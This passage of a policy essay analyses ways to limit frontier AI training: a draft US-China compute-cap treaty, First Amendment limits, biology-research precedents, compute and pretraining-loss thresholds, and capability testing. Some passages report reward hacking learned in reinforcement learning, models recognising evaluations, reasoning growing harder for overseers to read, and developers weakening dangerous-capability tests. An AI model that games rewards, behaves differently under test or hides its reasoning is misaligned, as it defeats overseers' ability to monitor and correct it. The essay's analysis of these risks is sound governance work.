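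The draft treaty addresses foreign competition more fully because China would accept the same cap as the United States. Each could inspect the other's facilities and use its own intelligence services to look for hidden ones. Other countries would have to join to obtain AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that without enforcement elsewhere, a deal between the two powers alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

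The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for intrusive inspections when they agreed, despite deep distrust, to inspect each other's nuclear weapons sites. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, even one failure would be too many. The threat of force is also least credible between the superpowers, where it matters most. Either might bomb a data centre in a small country, but attacking the other's would risk nuclear war. The treaty would therefore depend on both continuing to believe that superintelligence was too dangerous to build.

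They do not currently share that belief. President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU is still seeking an agreement on AI security. It has also backed a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries. Such a body could help with the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which countries share information and begin to track chips. Caps on training would take effect only in the fourth stage, after the United States and China had started to notify each other of their largest runs, negotiated the limits and tested ways to verify them.

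## Is it legitimate to forbid a kind of training or research?

If the United States and China agreed to cap training, they would forbid work that is legal today, even when it is done carefully. The cap would apply to everyone, so it would avoid many of the complaints about singling out companies. But developing AI involves writing code, sharing ideas and doing science, which liberal societies are reluctant to restrict.

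### Is training a model a form of speech?

In *Freedom First*, Friedman (2026) objects to what he calls a "prior restraint model" for AI, in which developers need a licence or official approval before releasing their work to the public. A prior restraint is a government order that bars people from communicating something, rather than a penalty imposed afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

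The presumption is hard to overcome. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. Under the test associated with that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge found that an article in The Progressive magazine met this test because it was said to explain how to build a hydrogen bomb. Another newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

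Whether AI developers can rely on these cases depends partly on whether computer code is speech. In the 1990s American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. A researcher named Bernstein argued that the rules prevented him from teaching, publishing or discussing at conferences an encryption program he had written. The courts agreed that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version that people write and read, because he had used it to exchange ideas with other researchers. But the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. In *Junger v. Daley*, a different appeals court also held that source code is protected, but said that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether code is speech.

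Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody reads. Chips are not speech. How hard a restriction would be to defend in court therefore depends on whether it limits release, training or the publication of research.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for releasing models if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If the scheme doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, the government needs only an important reason, and courts have accepted highway safety as one. Judges have often upheld software rules on this basis. In one case, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that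 code is speech, and the court let the prosecution continue. A test for instructions on making biological weapons does depend on content, so a court might demand a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. The Supreme Court has allowed a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack America. They are less sure that judges would accept a fear of losing control of AI, which may seem too abstract.

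An approval scheme for training runs would probably survive a legal challenge if it had the same safeguards. Mark and Scher think an outright ban on development is riskier because it would be close to the kind of order that the Supreme Court rejected in 1971. A cap on operations may be easier to defend than other bans because, unlike a ban on a named training method, it limits how much anyone may use their chips, whatever ideas their code expresses.

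Restrictions on publishing research face the greatest difficulty. The government would need hard evidence to meet the Pentagon Papers test if it classified AI findings and tried to enforce their secrecy. Mark and Scher found in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and the Hugging Face incident did too little damage to change that. Their conclusion is more credible because Scher helped write the draft treaty, which would ban some research.

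Friedman wants anyone who restricts AI to prove that the restriction is necessary, narrow and unlikely to concentrate power. A release licence with the four safeguards might meet that standard, but a general ban on publishing would be hard to justify under it. He prefers enforcing existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defamation. Those laws suit his examples, such as a biased hiring tool or a defamatory fake video, but they are less suited to irreversible harm.

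### May a government forbid scientists to find something out?

The objection from freedom of inquiry extends beyond American law. Nobody knows what a line of research will lead to, so officials who forbid it may also prevent a cure or leave a mistake uncorrected. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as the only way to make a cap on training last, since training methods keep improving.

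They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough to need no approval under the draft treaty. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

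This arithmetic supports restricting research if governments mean to stop the most advanced training for decades, but not if they mean to pause it for one year, because they could offset a year of ordinary progress by lowering the cap to a third of its current level. The case for restricting research therefore depends on how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues expect that to be very hard, but someone who expects it to take two years has much less reason to interfere with research.

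A ban on research also has to work, and nuclear physics offers an encouraging precedent. Before the United States had a bomb project, Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But these physicists were a small community in a new field, and they chose secrecy themselves. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many of the methods are public. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes a ban difficult, but they think a ban would still slow progress greatly because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

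They also hope the ban can be narrow, but admit it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Under the draft, member countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop everyone in their territory from doing it. An international technical body could change the definition of prohibited research as the field developed. A lecturer unsure what next year's definition would cover might drop more from a course than the rules required. A cap only on large training runs would not affect that lecturer.

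### Is a numerical limit arbitrary?

A cap of 10^24 operations forbids a training run slightly above the cap and lets officials approve one slightly below it, though nobody believes that danger begins exactly at that number. OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 operations to train gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, so the cap would forbid training another model like it. A smaller model trained on dangerous biological data might stay below the cap.

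Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. A limit of 70 miles an hour forbids driving at 75 on an empty road and allows 65 in heavy traffic. People accept this because drivers know the limit, the police can measure speed, and officers have less room to single out drivers they dislike. Separate laws against careless driving cover dangerous driving below the limit.

Like a speed limit, a compute cap is easy to state and fairly easy to measure, but there is less evidence for any particular number. Road engineers have decades of crash records, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes at different amounts of compute. Training with 10^24 operations will also produce a more capable model next year than this year, while driving at 70 will remain about as dangerous. And a cap may prevent a developer from ever building the model, whereas a speed limit only delays the driver. An arbitrary threshold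 is therefore easier to accept if crossing it means notifying officials than if it means abandoning the run.

The draft treaty allows exceptions to its cap. Each exception makes the cap less crude but gives back to officials some of the discretion that a fixed number was meant to remove.

An American agency would also have to justify its number in court. Judges can strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if it contradicts the evidence or ignores an important part of the problem. Mark and Scher expect AI to change faster than an agency can research and consult on a rule, so a number that was reasonable when officials proposed it might be hard to defend by the time it took effect.

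### Whom would inspectors have to watch?

A duty to notify officials of large runs requires little surveillance, but a cap requires more because anyone who broke it would try to hide the run. Inspectors would need access to data centres, which also hold private information about the people who use AI services. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see only what they need for their checks, but say research on verifying chip use is still at an early stage.

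Governments already inspect some businesses closely. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station, and slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. The draft treaty exempts small groups of chips, so monitoring would rarely affect hobbyists. If inspectors can avoid seeing users' data, monitoring data centres would mostly burden companies.

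Watching researchers would be more intrusive. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in related fields, track where they are employed, and place auditors in some organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would not reassure a researcher who had criticised that government. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They also raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

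Paying researchers is a less intrusive way to influence them. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That reply assumes somebody would otherwise build superintelligence fairly soon and manage to control it. If superintelligence is a long way off, people would live under the surveillance for years before it prevented anything.

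Leaving researchers alone would not always protect privacy, either. If training methods kept improving, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those computers. Governments that wanted a cap to last for decades might therefore have to choose between monitoring thousands of researchers and millions of computers, though they might not need to do either for a short pause.

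### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own research before it hurt anyone. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began working towards an experiment to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz gave up the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped to put animal DNA into bacteria two years later. This work showed that bacteria might one day make medicines, but it also increased the fear that dangerous genes could escape from a laboratory.

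In 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to pause two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type created self-copying DNA that carried genes for bacterial toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA. The letter had no legal force, and no government had ordered the pause.

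The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, attended by scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan how to contain the organisms when designing an experiment, and that the containment should match the estimated risk. Most work could resume on those terms, but the guidelines still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning toxin genes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, then issued its own guidelines. After nearly 50 years, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards but requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

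Critics complained that the scientists had treated the matter as technical, leaving out ethical questions and most of the people the technology might affect. Money also influenced events. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors later founded Genentech. In the later race to clone the insulin gene, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled such commercial races.

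The 1974 pause is a good precedent for briefly halting precisely described experiments, with a plan for deciding what comes next, but not for relying on AI companies' goodwill. Commercial pressure was only beginning to affect gene cloning at the time, whereas frontier AI developers already have billions of dollars at stake.

### Gain-of-function research: from pause to ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a virus or bacterium deadlier or more contagious, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 an American advisory board examined two studies in which scientists had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The board first asked the journals to leave out details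 that might help an attacker. It reversed that advice in March 2012, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In 2013 the health department began to review proposals for this research before funding them. One condition for funding was that the new virus could have evolved naturally. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because it stops scientists from creating a pandemic threat that would probably never have existed otherwise.

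The government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped funding projects that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. One group of scientists wanted to curtail such research until the risks had been measured objectively. Another, which included the leaders of the ferret studies, replied that the work was essential and its benefits too unpredictable for such a calculation. The pause lasted until December 2017, when, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records, the health department replaced it with case-by-case funding decisions.

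A broader review policy followed in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the government would tell the public little about the projects it reviewed. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend potentially dangerous research and write a stricter policy. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

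The White House science office approved the stricter policy on 20 July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences" (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it to spread or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline projects, within 90 days if practicable. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension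 continues until that guidance and the review system are in place.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy depends on what the research might lead to. That avoids the arbitrariness of a list but leaves scientists less certain about what they may do. Lipsitch thought that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, believed that the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The tuberculosis projects lend some support to these complaints.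 An AI law that banned "dangerous training" without a numerical threshold would draw the same complaints.

Temporary limits on this research have also tended to last. The 60-day pause lasted a year, the 2014 pause lasted three, and the 2025 suspension is now in its second year. Their scope has grown, from one type of flu in 2012 to any biological agent in 2026. Legislators who want a pause in AI training to be temporary should therefore write an end date into the law.

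The government's limits applied only to federally funded research. The government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping all such work in the United States would require a new statute. Withholding funding is milder than a ban, because a scientist who loses a grant may still do the experiment with other money. But withholding funding would do little to restrain frontier AI developers, who rely mainly on private money. The government would have to forbid their training runs outright, and would need a stronger justification to do so.

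The policy generally allows scientists to design a dangerous organism on a computer, but not to use federal money to make it. AI legislators could usefully draw a similar distinction by forbidding large training runs but leaving researchers free to publish and discuss the methods. This would avoid the hardest First Amendment problem, but methods would keep improving, so the cap on run size would have to fall.

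### Does it help that the rule applies to everyone?

Restricting an activity does not imply that anyone has done wrong, and a fixed cap leaves officials little room for favouritism. The restriction also applies to a laboratory that spends $900 million a year, which a $1 billion spending threshold would miss. If a kind of training is dangerous whoever does it, restricting it is fairer than regulating developers by size.

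How many developers the rule affects depends on where legislators set the compute threshold. Only a few companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would restrict mostly the same developers as a spending threshold. The draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 would also make a university wait for approval to use 16 H100 chips for just over a week, even if its model was far too weak to hurt anyone.

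Equal treatment can also favour companies that are already ahead. Under the draft treaty, a company that had trained a model above the cap before the treaty took effect could keep selling access to it, but a newcomer could not train a competitor. Under a ban, a careful developer cannot earn permission by improving its security, whereas a company suspended for poor security can get the suspension lifted by fixing it. An approval rule would let developers earn permission, but officials would have to judge applicants one at a time, which brings back the risk of favouritism.

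## Do limits on training still catch dangerous capabilities?

A cap on training treats all developers alike, but it prevents catastrophes only if larger runs produce more dangerous models. That was a fair assumption while developers improved models mainly by using more compute for pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were relying on this assumption just as the leading companies were turning to other methods of improving their models.

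### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Such a model tends to do better the longer it works on a question, so its abilities also depend on inference compute, the computing power used to run it. In December 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that progress had not stalled, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Clark wrote that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but that compute used after training now had to be counted too.

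Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports Clark's view. Epoch, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that this acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but it estimates that the acceleration began five months before o1's release, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation.

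A training cap doesn't limit inference compute. Someone with enough chips can get more out of a permitted model by letting it work for longer, but the cost rises steeply, so this weakens a cap most when the user is rich, such as a government or the developer itself. Developers usually plot these gains on a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so a straight line means that each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that such a chart alone can hardly show whether o1 reasons better than a program that simply tries many answers.

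Caputo also suspected that pretraining was reaching its limits, but the evidence from 2026 is against this. Pretraining has improved sharply again, though partly through better methods, which a limit on operations doesn't measure either.

### How long would a cap last?

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even while doing research as fast as it can. Developers would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for producing training data.

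In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A law that counted every stage of training would therefore not close the gap. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If they did, the state laws still cover Anthropic, because one model above 10^26 brings its developer under them. A rule applied to each model separately would not cover Anthropic's models below that threshold.

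Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

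A lower cap helps only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today would take C / 6^t after t years, and would fit under a cap after log(C / cap) / log(6) years. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, and compares the result with the threefold yearly improvement assumed in MIRI's draft treaty.

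| Operations needed for the same capability | If efficiency grows sixfold a year | If it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | After 15 months | After 25 months |
| 10^24, the main cap in MIRI's draft | After 31 months | After 50 months |
| 10^22, below which the draft requires no approval | After about 5 years | After more than 8 years |

If a cap of 10^26 operations blocked Larch's planned run of 3 × 10^26, Larch could wait about seven months and train an equally capable model within the cap.

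To keep blocking the same capability, legislators could lower the cap to a sixth of its level every year, but it would then affect ever smaller organisations. After 31 months, the cap would be about 10^24 operations. A training run of that size costs only about $700,000 at the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, so the cap would also block projects that many start-ups could afford.

Sixfold is an average, and individual advances can be much larger. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations. Magic's run took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, around half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020, and cost about $500,000. By that ratio, DeepSeek's run took some 8 × 10^24. MIRI's draft would prohibit a run of that size but would allow Magic's with the inspectors'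 approval. Magic compared models on how well they predict text, so the result doesn't show that every dangerous capability now takes a fiftieth of the operations. The computation needed for skills that depend on scarce data, for example in biology, may fall at a different rate.

### Limiting what the model has learned instead

If the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, a limit could apply to the result of pretraining rather than to the compute used. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) takes this approach, proposing common limits based partly on pretraining loss.

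Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how developers calculate this loss. They give the model some text, such as "I really like", and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, in this case "chocolate". They take the natural logarithm of that probability, drop the minus sign, and average the results over a large body of text that was not in the training data. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. OpenAI measures its models on its own code. GPT-4o scored about 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, which correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47%.

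Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability reaches about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, and he admits developers may not be testing for them. His example of a milestone that would let developers pass a limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

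OpenAI may be close to that range. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the company's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates frontier models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, the company would go from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

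That projection rests on a few models and a small sample of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the sudden bend in the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

Companies also can't directly compare their published loss figures, because models read text in tokens and developers divide words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the other splits the word in two and gives each half a 50% chance, its loss per token is 0.69, though it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a single limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. Several OpenAI staff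 replied that the proposal was not yet specific and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is indeed easy, since developers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But developers would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

### The argument about pacing

Pachocki and Amodei agree on more than this dispute suggests. In July 2026, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, along with more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted government support because no company could slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

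In September Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be useful. He thinks some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

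By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If research on training continues, such a delay has the same weakness as a cap. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, six weeks of progress cuts the compute needed for an equally capable model by almost a fifth. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic itself warned that developers could use the time gained by a limit on pretraining to find better training methods.

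How the pace is measured also affects which companies benefit. A limit on operations favours the company with the most efficient methods, and a limit on pretraining loss favours the one best at reinforcement learning. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it proposed rules for its industry. That is a reason for somebody other than the companies to choose the measure, though it doesn't make Kaplan's technical arguments wrong.

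### Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that his evidence combines the published losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

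| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company can be compared. A limit that barred OpenAI from reaching a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models have nearly the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first.

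In more recent models, the fall in loss also doesn't reliably predict the rise in score. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. The loss fell more between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, by 0.006, but the score rose by only 2 points. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart.

A supporter of Pachocki could answer that GPT-4.5 had not had o3's training in reasoning and might have become stronger than o3 with it, so its lower loss revealed potential that its score did not. This is a good reason to treat low loss as a warning, but a regulator who relied on loss alone would still have let through the most capable model in the table's OpenAI rows.

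Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how quickly the weights settle near the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or leave the test text in a format that the model had rarely seen. Reinforcement learning could then restore the abilities that matter. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer that raised it would lose no business. But a developer that wanted to lower a general capability score would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to notice a lie.

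Commentators on LessWrong disagreed about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would surely be easy to raise the loss while barely harming useful abilities. Davidmanheim accepted that deliberate sabotage on a known test would be trivial, but thought most other measures were even easier to manipulate. The tricks Kaplan lists would be harder to hide from embedded evaluators who could see the training settings and choose the test text.

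His last objection is that a limit could make models more dangerous. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and might move ordinary text prediction into that stage to avoid the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises. When one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

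To support this, Kaplan published scores from automated checks for misaligned behaviour, where lower means less misbehaviour, in four models that had gone through the same later training. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. All four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score.

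OpenAI is more worried that, as stronger pretraining lowers loss, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human overseers less to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its own reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring will also improve, and that unrestrained reinforcement learning is the greater risk. The published figures can't settle this, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical models, one limited in pretraining and the other in reinforcement learning, and compared how well people could control them.

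### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

A law could restrict a model once tests show that it can do something dangerous, rather than predict danger from operations or loss. Companies already use this method voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name intolerable capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about development or release. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training to build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

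This approach would have caught o3 if o3 had been dangerous, regardless of how the model acquired its abilities. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for models with and without improved instructions and tools, on the same tests of programming, hacking and AI research. If a developer tests a model with poor tools and a criminal later supplies better ones, the official result will have been too low.

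Developers would also have a financial reason to test badly. Suppose Larch would have to spend $50 million on extra security if a test found that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A thorough test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding this, so the expected cost of testing is $17 million. Larch could reduce that cost without making the model any less dangerous. If it had no duty to test, it could skip the test. If it had such a duty, it could still choose a weaker test that finds the ability only 10% of the time, which would cut its expected security cost from $15 million to $5 million.

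Kaplan's point that companies won't lower their own scores doesn't help much here. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens, so Larch would lose no sales by scoring poorly on that test.

Legislators can remove the incentive to avoid testing by basing the duty to test on another fact, such as the developer's spending or the size of the run. They could also require the expensive security until a test shows that the model doesn't need it, as Heim and Koessler suggest. Larch would then want to test, but it would want a reassuring result even more, so someone else would have to choose the methods and run the tests. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the developer's best tools and enough time, but they may still struggle with models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem that Pachocki expects to grow.

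### What would a combined measure need?

Because each measure misses something, Kaplan proposes using several. According to 机器之心, he would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a general capability score measured after all training is complete, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a record of how far AI has taken over AI research. Embedded evaluators would examine unreleased internal models. Developers would also wait a number of days before letting a new model work on improving AI, to give the evaluators time to finish.

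The rules would have to specify what happens when a model meets one condition but not the other. Suppose a limit applied to any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.88 and a capability score above 145. It would have missed GPT-4.5, whose score was too low, and o3, whose loss was too high. A limit that required only one of these conditions would have caught both models. It would also restrict some harmless models, so low loss alone should lead to extra testing and better security, while a confirmed dangerous capability should justify stopping further training or use.

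A general score also needs a margin for error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal limit had been 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. Regulators also couldn't tell from a high score whether a model excels at chemistry or at tax law, so the law would still need separate tests for each serious danger.

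None of these measures stops developers from discovering better methods while they wait. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers to limit the compute that companies spend on research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. Each company would record every job its chips ran and publish the share that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that simple record-keeping would be too easy to cheat, but think that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%.

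A limit on research compute would slow the decline in the cost of dangerous models, which a cap on single runs can't do. The limit has to be an absolute amount rather than a share of the company's compute, because a company with 3.3 times as many chips could do as much research with 20% of them as it used to do with 66%. It also needs a workable definition of research that makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let companies avoid the limit by relabelling this research. They leave out activities that need little compute, so the limit wouldn't cover a researcher with a good idea and a few chips.

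## What happened when the US government restricted developers and models without a new statute?

In 2026, the US government used existing powers to restrict one developer and hold back three models. The Pentagon excluded the developer from its supply chain, the Commerce Department cut off access to two of the developer's models, and officials asked a rival to limit the launch of a third model.

### The Pentagon excludes a supplier

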